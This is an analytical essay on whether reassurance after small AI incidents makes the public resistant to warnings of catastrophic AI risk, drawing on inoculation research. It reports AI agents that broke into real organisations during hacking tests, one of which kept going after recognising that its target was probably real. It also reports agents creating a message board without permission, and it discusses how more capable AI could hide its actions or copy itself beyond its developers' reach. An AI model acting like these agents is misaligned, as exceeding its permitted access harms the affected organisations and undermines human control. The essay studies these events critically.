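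This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Sandman points out that investigators search for earlier near misses after an accident and almost always find some. They seldom look at plants that did not explode, which may have had just as many. Knowing whether the faults were useful warnings would require comparing the plants that exploded with those that did not. Gwern's claim that there will be no AI warning shots also goes beyond his argument, because an event that people can interpret in two ways may still persuade many of them, as Three Mile Island did.

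### Who is able to take the warning

Some campaigners for AI safety conclude from this that people take an event as a warning only if they already have a way to understand it. Imagine that an AI agent shuts down a bank's payments for an afternoon because the outage helps it finish a task. Customers first hear that the bank has a technical fault, then that hackers may be responsible. When the true cause comes out a month later, those who know the catastrophic-risk argument will recognise a system taking more control than its makers intended. Most of the others will remember that their cards did not work. The campaigners therefore want to explain the danger before an incident happens.

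Space engineering offers some support for this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by business professor Peter Madsen, who studied faults on unmanned NASA flights over two decades. NASA was more likely to report near misses when it put safety above other goals and stressed how much a project mattered. Even people who work with spacecraft seem to need a reason to see a fault as a near miss. Sandman similarly advises safety managers who want employees to learn from a near miss to show first that such events do sometimes lead to accidents, and then to stress how lucky everyone was this time.

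If people without the right background do not see an incident as a warning, it will neither persuade them that AI is dangerous nor inoculate them, because it does not threaten their belief that humans will stay in control. Those who understand the incident best may already accept the catastrophic-risk argument, and so have no such belief to protect. The first premise is therefore most plausible for people in between, who know enough to see why an escaped agent might matter but still expect humans to stay in charge.

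A course can give people that background and a small failure together. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes one in which students use AI systems, see them fail, and learn when to check their answers. A student might trust a chatbot that confidently invents a reference, or one that agrees with whatever she tells it. Komissarov expects students to start out impressed, become disillusioned, and end up trusting AI for some tasks and not for others. He bases his approach partly on McGuire and argues that being fooled once teaches people more than being told that AI makes mistakes.

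He says the idea is untested for AI, and so far he supports it only with informal observations of his own students. It also stretches McGuire's theory, as he partly acknowledges, because he wants to teach a new skill rather than protect an existing belief. Still, his course uses AI failures to teach students caution, whereas in the claim about small incidents, the public sees a failure and then hears that there is no need to worry. If inoculation works in both cases, the same failure could make people slower to trust AI or slower to fear it, depending on how it is explained to them.

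## Whether reassurance after an incident works as a refutation

Many people explained the 2026 incidents to the public, mostly in ways that made them sound less frightening than the headlines did. The second premise holds only if people believe these explanations and if the explanations, like McGuire's essays, answer the objection that unsettled their audience.

Even a true explanation of an incident may not weaken the argument for catastrophic risk. To refute that argument, the explanation has to give people a reason to doubt at least one of the argument's steps, such as the claim that people may be unable to stop systems more capable than today's.

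### What people said about the incidents

The mildest explanation was that the agents had no hostile purpose. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, described the models as "hyper-focused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", the hacking test they were taking. Anthropic later found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The company saw no evidence of any model "pursuing a goal of its own", according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found no escape from the test environment and no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

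These statements answer the common fear that AI has turned against people. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* makes the case more carefully. The agents were still working on tasks people had given them, and people could intervene. Stronger evidence of lost control would be agents that pursued their own goals, resisted attempts to stop them, or repeatedly broke through the controls meant to contain them. This reassurance is better than most because it includes the evidence that should change readers' minds.

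But according to the catastrophic-risk argument, a machine with slightly wrong aims could cause a catastrophe even if it isn't hostile. In its statement, OpenAI also described the models as going to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal, which is close to what the argument's proponents fear.

Anthropic blamed a badly configured test in another explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a setup shared with an outside testing firm let them reach the internet. The models mistook real companies for practice targets. Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems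 the aims their makers intend.

This can be a strong defence. A locksmith who opens the wrong house because his employer gave him the wrong address is not a burglar. One of the three models also stopped once it concluded that the system it had entered was real. But being given the wrong address does not explain why another model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In some cases it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise.

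Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved, or about one in 23,500. Most of the runs it reviewed may have had no route to the internet, so this low rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real target if it could reach one.

A month later Anthropic changed its explanation. It still blamed its operational security, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two alignment issues, one of which was "motivated reasoning". Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. Correcting the account was honest, but anyone who had accepted the original lost part of their reason for calm. McGuire never withdrew a refutation he had given his students, so his experiments do not show how withdrawing one affects a belief.

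Security specialists mostly blamed negligence. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI was being "completely reckless", because it ran its models in poorly isolated environments and did not watch them closely enough to stop them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agreed in a September 2026 essay for their site, AI as Normal Technology. They called the incidents "primarily a security story" and argued that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

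Of all the explanations, this one comes closest to answering the catastrophic-risk argument. If known precautions would have contained the agents, people could have controlled them but didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that an AI system outside its makers' control must lead to catastrophe. They prefer to identify specific dangers, such as automated hacking, and defend against each. They think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers grow gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. If that continues, people will see small failures first and have time to respond.

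A difficulty with that last inference is that people can only count the failures they have noticed, so agents that concealed their actions well would be missing from the record. According to Hamit, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not find it until July, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities if companies invest enough. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. A reader who accepts their explanation therefore has to trust companies, which are still racing one another, to start taking precautions that they neglected this time.

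The two researchers also describe society's reaction as "fierce", even though the harms were relatively small. If they are right, reassurance did not calm everybody. But this is their impression rather than a measurement, and somebody who is angry at OpenAI and wants it punished may still have accepted the security explanation completely and believe that a more careful company could control its AI.

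Other critics blamed the press. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because he knew the password was just a surname and a room number. She cites the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) collects some of the wilder descriptions. A member of Congress wrote that the agents had a leader they had picked and "kamikaze" members, and a widely cited blog post credited them with several civilisations.

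These critics are right that such words imply intentions nobody has established, but describing the break-in more plainly doesn't change what happened. Higgins himself argues that either OpenAI's setup permitted the agents to reach Hugging Face or its safeguards were inadequate, and inadequate safeguards are what worries people about control. He also writes that the agents coordinated as instructed, but the outside investigators found that the agents set up their message board without permission. He makes a better point about the limits of that investigation, which did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

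In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) goes beyond the incidents and calls the claim of mass extinction "completely unsubstantiated". Much of his case is that there is no evidence software is about to become aware as humans are. The catastrophic-risk argument does not depend on awareness, so he gives readers an answer to a claim its proponents need not make. He also says the people giving the warnings lack the experience and credentials to do so. Readers could use that point against many later warnings, but it does not show the warnings are wrong.

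The remaining explanation was that the danger made good publicity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story", and traced the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) links that announcement to Microsoft's later $1 billion investment. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, complained that both companies came out of the Hugging Face story looking great. OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while also appearing responsible.

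Companies benefit from seeming powerful, and OpenAI's statement called its models' hacking abilities "state-of-the-art". But Straight Arrow notes that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was the source. A company can also exploit a real event for publicity, so its motive for an announcement is weak evidence of whether anyone can control the agents. Thickstun's more substantial argument is that computer systems need not become less secure if attackers and defenders have comparable AI. This reasonably answers fears about hacking, but it does not address agents that escape their own developer's control.

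The publicity explanation is a much stronger reason to discount the next warning if it comes from an AI company than if it comes from someone with nothing to sell. Of these explanations, only the security one both applies to future systems and gives a reason to doubt the catastrophic-risk argument itself, and the two researchers who explain it best attach conditions to it.

### Messages issued before a crisis

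No experiment has tested whether reassurance after an AI incident works as a refutation, but researchers have studied messages that companies and governments might issue before a crisis. In 1995 Burgoon, Pfau and Birk tested advocacy advertising, in which a company argues for its position on a public issue. They expected it to be more useful for keeping supporters than for winning people over. In their experiment, the advertising protected both people's attitudes and the company's credibility against a later message for the other side.

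Pfau and Wan applied inoculation theory to company crises in 2004. *Countering accusations with inoculation* (Einwiller and Johar, 2013) describes Pfau and Wan's finding that messages issued before a crisis helped among people who already liked the company but had no effect on people who were neutral or hostile. If the same holds for AI, a developer's reassurance would mostly protect the confidence of people who already trusted the developer.

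Einwiller and Johar suspected that critics could still be persuaded. Their experiment used a real accusation that an electronics chain advertised bargains to draw in customers but didn't stock enough of them. Members of an online consumer panel first said how strongly they identified with the chain. Some then saw an advertisement explaining how it kept its shops well stocked. Others saw the same advertisement, but it opened by acknowledging the criticism, which made it a refutation. A control group saw neither version. Ten days later, everyone read a newspaper article containing the accusation.

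The analysis compared the quarter of participants who identified most with the chain with the quarter who identified least. After exclusions, this left 136 people, labelled fans and critics in the table. All measures used seven-point scales.

| Advertisement seen first | Fans: change in attitude | Critics: change in attitude | Critics: belief in the accusation | Critics: likelihood of spreading it |
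|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −0.96 | 4.83 | 5.29 |
| Supportive | −0.39 | −0.70 | 4.43 | 5.18 |
| Refutational | −0.52 | −0.23 | 4.15 | 4.05 |

The refutation protected critics' attitudes and made them less likely to pass the accusation on. Fans' attitudes worsened slightly regardless of what they had seen. As McGuire's theory predicts, critics who had read the refutation could list more arguments against the accusation, an average of 1.45 compared with 0.50 in the control group. The results fit his account of threat less well, because fans found the accusation more threatening than critics did but gained less from the refutation.

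Einwiller and Johar suggest that critics read the refutation carefully because it began with something bad about a company they disliked, and so took in the answer too. If so, a statement that opens by admitting a serious failure could reach people who distrust AI companies. But each group had only 20 to 27 people, and the result contradicts Wan and Pfau's.

This accusation also differs from an AI incident in that a court had cleared the electronics chain, while agents really did break into Hugging Face. Einwiller and Johar consider inoculation suitable only when an accusation is false. For a true one, they point to research on *stealing thunder*, in which an organisation reveals its own failure before others do. This tends to make the organisation more credible and the crisis seem less severe.

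Anthropic's disclosure in July fits that description fairly well, since it reported break-ins that the organisations it reached had not noticed. OpenAI's fits less well, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and outsiders had exposed some of the later cases. A company that discloses an incident before others do might calm people without refuting anything, because it seems honest.

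Attempts to prepare the public can backfire. In *Corporate advertising as inoculation against negative news* (2002), people who saw a negative news report and an advertisement promoting the organisation's image had worse attitudes than people who saw only the report. One possible reason is that boasting makes bad news look worse. An AI company that spends years telling people how safe its products are could get the same reaction after an incident.

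The experiment closest to the AI case concerned terrorism. In 2016 the communication researcher Bobi Ivanov and his colleagues published a study of 355 Americans, which Communication Currents' *Warning Sign* (2016) summarises. Half of the participants read a message presented as coming from the head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), on the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The message conceded that people might lack confidence in the department, then described attacks the department had prevented and its ability to respond to others. It claimed that the government had done "a remarkable job of preventing such attacks", as quoted in the National Communication Association's *Inoculation Messages*.

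Everyone then read a simulated report that an airliner had exploded over Nevada, killing 253 people. Participants who had read the message were more confident than the others that the department could prevent attacks and limit their effects. They also felt better able to adjust to what had happened and more positive about flying.

Here the protected belief was that the authorities had a danger under control, and a disaster in the news, rather than an essay, challenged it. People who had read a few paragraphs stayed more confident in an agency's ability to prevent attacks just after it had apparently failed to prevent one. This is the best support so far for the idea that reassurance could make people slower to lose faith in human control of AI.

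But the message did not reduce people's fear of flying immediately after the news. People can evidently be confident in officials and still be afraid, so someone frightened by an AI disaster might still believe that the people in charge can cope. The message also did not persuade readers that skilled officials had foiled earlier plots. This is puzzling, because the department's successes were the main evidence it offered. Readers may have become more confident because an official sounded frank and capable, without accepting his argument.

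### Reassurance between incidents

All these messages came before the crisis. A company's statement after an AI incident has to both repair the damage from that incident and prepare people for the next one. Sellnow, in *Synthesizing Instruction and Inoculation in Tailored Crisis Communication Messages of Self-Efficacy*, proposed using inoculation both before a crisis and at the start of recovery, when it might help people regain confidence sooner. McGuire's refutations also worked after an attack, at least within a single session, so reassurance could still work as a refutation even though it comes after the incident.

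It is harder to judge whether reassurance works as a refutation when incidents keep happening. If a company says in July that it has fixed the fault, and its agents break into another company in September, the new incident contradicts the reassurance. Nothing in McGuire's tooth-brushing experiments could have contradicted the refutations in this way. The DHS message also contained a promise that the simulated explosion seemed to break, and the message still helped. But those participants saw only one apparently broken promise, in an experiment, while the public in 2026 saw many incidents over several months.

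A company's explanation of what caused an incident should hold up better than a promise that the problem is fixed. If the company said its test was misconfigured, a later incident with a different cause does not prove it wrong, but people will probably judge a promise by whatever happens next.

### Who gives the reassurance

Psychologists use *source credibility* to mean how much an audience trusts a speaker to know the subject and tell the truth about it. Credibility matters less when people can check an argument for themselves. McGuire's students could judge whether yearly check-ups would swamp the medical system, but a newspaper reader cannot inspect an AI company's test records and has to take somebody's word for what they contain.

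Reassurance from an independent investigator can be much stronger evidence than reassurance from the company. Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an incident was properly contained. She expects the company to say it was contained 95 per cent of the time if that is true and 80 per cent of the time if it is false. The company's statement should then raise her estimate only to 64 per cent. If she expects an independent investigator to say the same thing 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false, the investigator's statement should raise her estimate from 60 to 87 per cent.

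The company's statement is weak evidence even if it is true, because she expected to hear it whether or not it was true. For the same reason, admissions are stronger evidence than reassurances, and she learns more from Anthropic's later mention of alignment issues than from its earlier denial. The most persuasive reassurance should come from people who have the necessary access and no stake in the answer, or who would normally be expected to complain. Hugging Face's chief executive would normally be expected to complain, but he said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. By then, however, the two companies had announced that they were working together.

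Inoculation can work even when people are distrustful. A Hong Kong experiment with 123 students, *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, compared messages about COVID-19 vaccines at a time of low political trust. Messages that warned of misinformation and addressed both sides worked, while ordinary health advocacy backfired. Together with the result for the electronics chain's critics, this suggests that distrustful people may accept a message that addresses an objection when they would reject simple encouragement. But both studies were small, and neither involved a series of real incidents.

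### When the same company reassures and warns

AI companies are unusual because some reassure the public about an incident while warning that AI may become impossible to control. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot "for the world", and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the heads of Anthropic and xAI in calling for slower development.

A company can believe, without contradiction, that one incident had a narrow cause and that more capable systems will be much more dangerous. But McGuire never refuted an objection in his essays and then told readers that the same objection would probably turn out to be right. If people take in both of the company's messages, it has reassured them about one event and also given them the argument for catastrophic risk.

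Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, is less charitable. She told The Indian Express that companies "oscillate, opportunistically" between two descriptions of their systems. She says they present a system as autonomous and surprising, and themselves as its concerned guardian, when the harm is spectacular, but call it only a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. In her view, both descriptions move responsibility away from the company.

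How this affects the public depends on which message people think is self-serving. People who believe companies exaggerate danger to attract investors will discount the warning and may still believe the reassurance. Those who believe companies play down their mistakes to avoid lawsuits will do the opposite, and others may distrust both messages. Only the first group would become more resistant to the catastrophic-risk argument in the way the premise requires, and they would be applying an uneven standard by trusting the company's comforting statement about its product but not its frightening one.

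### Warning people about the reassurance

Critics can also undermine a reassurance by telling people to expect it. *Metainoculation* means warning people that an inoculation message is itself an attempt to influence them. Banas and Miller tested it in 2013 with a film claiming that the official account of the September 11 attacks was false. Some participants first read an inoculation that either corrected the film's facts or pointed out flaws in its logic. Both versions made people more resistant to the film than a control message did, and the factual one worked better. The inoculation was less effective for participants who were also warned about it.

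In that study, the warning against an accurate inoculation left people more open to the film's false claims. Metainoculation, like inoculation, works whether or not the message it warns against is true. Ceylan did something similar when she told readers to "look past the framing" of the companies' announcement, as do journalists who describe an explanation as spin. If many people hear such warnings before the reassurance, the second premise is less likely to be true.

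The same critics also attack the companies' warnings. OpenAI's announcement described the incident as both dangerous and contained, so Ceylan's remark that the announcement was marketing could make a reader doubt either claim.

Warning people that someone will try to persuade them sometimes backfires. Wood and Quinn found that when a topic mattered little to people, such a warning shifted them towards the message's position before the message arrived. They suggest that people dislike thinking of themselves as gullible, and that agreeing in advance lets them feel nobody persuaded them. Someone with little interest in AI might respond to warnings about corporate spin by deciding that the incident probably wasn't serious.

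Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have tried to answer reassurance before it comes. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much more intelligent than people would kill everyone. The book's online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* lists excuses they expect people to make for alarming AI behaviour, for example that it happened only in "contrived lab scenarios" or that the AI was "just roleplaying".

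They answer that harm need not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human do not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI systems may therefore do nothing clearly alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. If a reader accepts this, being told that an incident did little damage should not reassure her much about future systems.

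They also predict what companies would say after a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better one for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say that it had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was to make it more intelligent. A reader who first meets these arguments in a critic's words, with the critic's answers, has in effect been inoculated against them, which in this case protects the belief that AI is dangerous.

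The supplement dates from August 2025, so some of its claims can be compared with the events of the following year. Anthropic's explanation that its models had taken real companies for part of an exercise is close to "just roleplaying". The supplement also says that people had met earlier warning signs with a "collective shrug", and it predicts that each more competent escape attempt will seem like old news, which it calls the "Lemoine effect". The reaction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as fierce was hardly a shrug, though people may still lose interest if the incidents continue.

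Refuting reassurances in advance can lead people to reject sound ones too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have reasons to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds. Someone who dismisses every reassuring statement for this reason will never accept one, however good the evidence for it. If the claim about small incidents is right, the public would become closed to sound warnings in the same way.

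A good reassurance could, however, meet the standard in the supplement by showing that the cause of the incident was found and fixed. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that it probably started in damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse. They then changed the spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI companies, which usually retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

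By that standard, Anthropic's first account explained how its models reached the internet but not why one of them continued after recognising that its target was probably real. "Motivated reasoning" describes the behaviour better but doesn't explain what in the model caused it. An engineer who could identify that cause, and show that the same explanation applied to more capable systems, would have a much stronger reply to the catastrophic-risk argument than any company gave in 2026.

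## Whether resistance carries over to larger warnings

Suppose a woman reads about the attack on Hugging Face, learns that the agents escaped from a badly isolated test, and stops worrying about it. The third premise holds only if this also makes her harder to persuade later, when someone argues that far more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Her resistance has to extend to an argument she has never seen rebutted and last until she hears it. If she faces a disaster instead, her resistance has to survive that too.

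### Arguments that nobody has refuted

McGuire's students sometimes resisted objections that he had not refuted for them, though usually less well than the ones he had. Later researchers looked for *cross-protection*, in which a message that defends one opinion also protects related opinions. In a 2012 experiment with 120 young adults, Parker, Ivanov and Compton inoculated participants against pressure to have unprotected sex. The inoculation also helped them resist pressure to binge drink, which the researchers had not prepared them for.

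*Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* describes a later experiment with 118 people. Some read an inoculation message on one topic, and the researchers then attacked everyone's views on three related topics. The inoculated people changed their minds less, and counter-arguing seemed to explain most of the protection. Someone who has practised answering one argument may start looking for flaws in others like it.

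Both experiments were small, and their topics may have made cross-protection easy. A student who has learned to resist pressure from her friends about sex can use much the same reply when they offer her another drink. A reply such as "the test was badly configured" is harder to reuse because it concerns only one test.

Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-Based Inoculation Against Real-World Misinformation*, measured how much resistance carries over to manipulation techniques that people weren't trained to spot. They recruited 2,188 people through the website of the Bad News game and tested them on misinformation that had gone viral. Playing the game improved resistance by 0.37 standard deviations when the misinformation used a technique from the game, but by only 0.10 when it did not. About a quarter of the benefit carried over, compared with roughly half in McGuire's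 1964 experiment.

Another result is more favourable to the premise. Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, attacked people's attitudes more than once, as happens when the public hears several warnings. Refutational messages protected people equally well whether the additional attack repeated the first or differed from it. But the study compared the attacks with each other, so it does not show how people respond to objections unlike the refuted ones. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (2025) reports that findings on that question are still mixed.

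Some protection against new arguments therefore seems likely, but it weakens as those arguments become less like the ones people have already seen answered. How much protection could extend to the argument for catastrophic risk depends on what that argument has in common with a typical reassurance.

### What a reassurance leaves unanswered

In *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, summarize the argument for catastrophic risk in a passage quoted in *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness*. They warn that "Without sufficient caution, we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", and that human intervention would then fail. Cybercrime, manipulation and other harms could escalate rapidly, they write, and this could end in enormous loss of life, or even human extinction.

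Suppose an AI company makes the following statement, in which each sentence is similar to something a company said in 2026: "Our agents were only trying to complete the test we had set them. A configuration mistake let them reach the internet. We have stopped them and corrected the mistake. No customers were harmed."

| Step in the warning | What the company's statement offers against it |
|---|---|
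| Developers may not be cautious enough | Nothing, because the company admits a mistake |
| People may lose control of AI systems | People lost control of these agents but regained it |
| They may be unable to regain it | They managed it this time, with these agents |
| Harm could then escalate rapidly | It did not escalate, but people had regained control |
| The result could be mass death or extinction | Nothing |

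The company's opening sentence does not appear in the table because the warning does not depend on hostile systems.

The sentence about the configuration mistake supports the warning. Hinton and Bengio's group made their prediction conditional on developers taking too little care, which this developer admits to doing. A reader may still find the admission comforting, because people can correct mistakes.

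"We have stopped them" comes closest to a refutation, since it shows that human intervention can work. But a more capable system might hide its actions for longer, or copy itself to computers its developer could not reach. Stopping the July agents is evidence about the next system only to the extent that the two are alike, and the people giving the warning expect the next one to be harder to stop.

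The lack of harm is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. The warning is that harm would escalate *after* people had permanently lost control. They had not permanently lost control here, so people who accept the warning and people who reject it would both have expected limited damage.

Logically, then, a person could believe all of the company's statement and still have almost no new reason to reject the argument for catastrophic risk. To refute that argument, the company would need evidence about future systems, such as evidence that its methods for detecting and stopping agents improve at least as fast as the agents do.

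But people do not usually compare messages step by step. A reader may remember only that a fuss about AI getting out of control came to nothing, and she can apply that lesson to any later warning, however different it is from the first. Something similar may have happened to the students in McGuire's research who found an attack less credible after reading refutations of objections it did not use.

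Honest reassurance should therefore carry over less to other warnings the more careful it is. A precise explanation of one incident gives people little to use against a different warning, while they can use "people always panic about AI and nothing ever happens" against any warning.

### How long protection lasts

Most people who hear about an AI incident will not meet a serious argument for catastrophic risk the same day. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, followed people for two or three months after they had played either Bad News or Tetris. In one experiment the participants took further tests at regular intervals. In another they took none between the day of the game and the end. These are their average ratings of how reliable false news items were, on a seven-point scale:

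| Group | Before playing | Straight after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, tested regularly | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.49 (three months) |
| Tetris, tested regularly | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.20 (three months) |
| Bad News, not tested in between | 3.14 | 2.64 | 2.90 (two months) |
| Tetris, not tested in between | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.32 (two months) |

When players were tested regularly, the effect of Bad News lasted the full three months. Without regular tests, players lost about half of their initial improvement within two months, and the remaining difference from the Tetris group was no longer reliable. Each group had 60 people or fewer by the end, so the exact figures are uncertain.

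The tests seem to have helped people remember what they had learned by making them use it before they forgot it. Even a single test on the first day may matter. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from two experiments, with 503 and 673 participants. Researchers normally test people straight after an inoculation, so many studies may have made its effects seem to last longer than they would in ordinary life, where newspaper readers are not tested on why the Hugging Face agents did so little damage.

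The largest set of experiments on this is Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, with 11,759 participants in total. Some of them received a *booster*, a second message about nine days after the first. The table gives the size of the benefit in standard deviations, compared with people who had received no inoculation:

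| First message | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not reliable) | not reliable | not reliable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Of the three, the text is the most like a reassurance after an incident, because it answered one specific claim. It prepared people for a misleading petition that suggested scientists disagreed about whether humans are causing global warming. Its benefit nearly halved in eight days, then fell by only about another quarter over the next three weeks. People who read it twice did better after a month than people who read it once, but chance could explain the difference.

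This pattern fits forgetting, which is usually fastest at first, but not McGuire's idea that resistance to new objections builds over the first days. Maertens and colleagues also found that people's memory of the inoculation predicted their later resistance much better than their motivation to resist did.

They tested this directly by comparing three boosters for the video. One repeated the video, one reminded viewers how to spot manipulative language, and one only warned viewers again that misinformation was a threat. After a month, the benefit was 0.44 for viewers who had seen the reminder and 0.26 for those who had seen the warning, which was hardly better than the 0.23 for those who had seen no booster. The warning also did not make viewers more motivated.

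### What would make a second incident a booster

These results suggest that a new incident would strengthen people's resistance only if it reminded them of the reassurance they had accepted last time. News that agents have broken into another company is, by itself, more like the video that only repeated the threat. The reassurance would have to reach many of the same people again, probably within a few weeks, and include an explanation they recognised.

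The timing in 2026 was about right for boosters, since companies disclosed or explained incidents in July, August and September. But the explanations varied too much, from a badly configured test to a model's "motivated reasoning". People following the incidents had to learn a new answer each time, so each explanation was more like a first dose than a booster.

Most of the explanations included the point that little harm had resulted. People could easily remember that, and each new incident would remind them of it. But this part of the reassurance does the least to answer the catastrophic-risk argument.

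No one in the 2025 experiments received more than one booster. Maertens and colleagues think that forgetting might level off after several boosters, but they did not test this. A public that heard the same convincing answer ten times in a year could therefore become more resistant than any of their participants.

### What people tell one another

The claim about small incidents concerns the whole public, and many people will hear about an incident from a friend or relative who read the news. If inoculated people pass on what they learned, a reassurance could protect far more people than it reached directly.

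In *The general content of postinoculation talk*, Ivanov, Sims and colleagues (2015) found that inoculated people were more likely than others to pass on material from the message they had read and to add relevant points of their own. Their listeners were also more likely to challenge them. Being challenged could strengthen their resistance by giving them practice, or weaken it if they defended their view badly.

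Talking about a message does not necessarily protect the listener. *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) describes a test of this with Bad Vaxx, the game about vaccine misinformation. Players wrote a short message to protect someone who had not played. About ten days later, other people each read one of these messages and wrote their own, which a third group then read. The study had 3,805 participants after exclusions.

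Over the next ten days, people who had read a player's message were better than the comparison group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.13 standard deviations. Players who had gone through the game a second time were better by 0.43 standard deviations. The 0.13 difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a moderate benefit. The result for the third group was even less certain.

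In their messages, players often mentioned emotional stories and conspiracy theories, which the game had taught them about. By the second retelling, those terms were no longer among the most common words, and what remained was mostly general advice to check sources. An analysis of Reddit discussions for the same project, JITSUVAX, found that people argued against misinformation more after somebody shared an inoculation game, but the increase was tiny, about 0.035 standard deviations.

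An explanation of an AI incident would probably lose its details in the same way. "The agents reached the internet because of a configuration mistake, which the company has corrected" might become "apparently it was nothing". The listener would then be reassured without knowing why, and would have nothing to use against a later argument. Or a friend might pass on only the alarming half, that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company. These experiments cannot show which is more likely, because the researchers asked the players to write something protective.

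### How far warnings of catastrophe persuade people

Inoculation can prevent only as much persuasion as would otherwise have happened. If the catastrophic-risk argument barely persuades people who have never heard of an AI incident, hearing about one cannot make the argument much less persuasive.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how much such warnings move opinion, with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does.

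Their other result matters more for resistance. The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. People thought AI much more likely to cause the present harms than to threaten humanity's survival, whichever headlines they had seen.

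So the warnings had only a small effect. If an earlier reassurance removed 30 per cent of that effect, as refutations of different objections did in McGuire's 1964 experiment, the public would end up about 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale than without it. That difference could matter in a close vote, but it would be hard to notice.

But a few headlines are a weak version of the argument. McGuire's full-length essays changed the beliefs of uninoculated students much more. A book or a long conversation about AI might also persuade people far more than headlines do, so an inoculation would have more persuasion to prevent. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in the first half of 2024, before anyone had read about AI agents attacking a company, so the same headlines might now have a larger or smaller effect.

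In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They think that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Based partly on messages they tested with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health.

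They write as advocates looking for messages that will mobilise people, and someone can accept an argument without campaigning about it. But if they are right, people would ignore many warnings of extinction even if no AI incident had ever happened, which could easily be mistaken for inoculation. Their reasoning also gives some support to the warning-shot view, because an attack on a real company is much more concrete than a prediction of human extinction.

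### A larger outbreak

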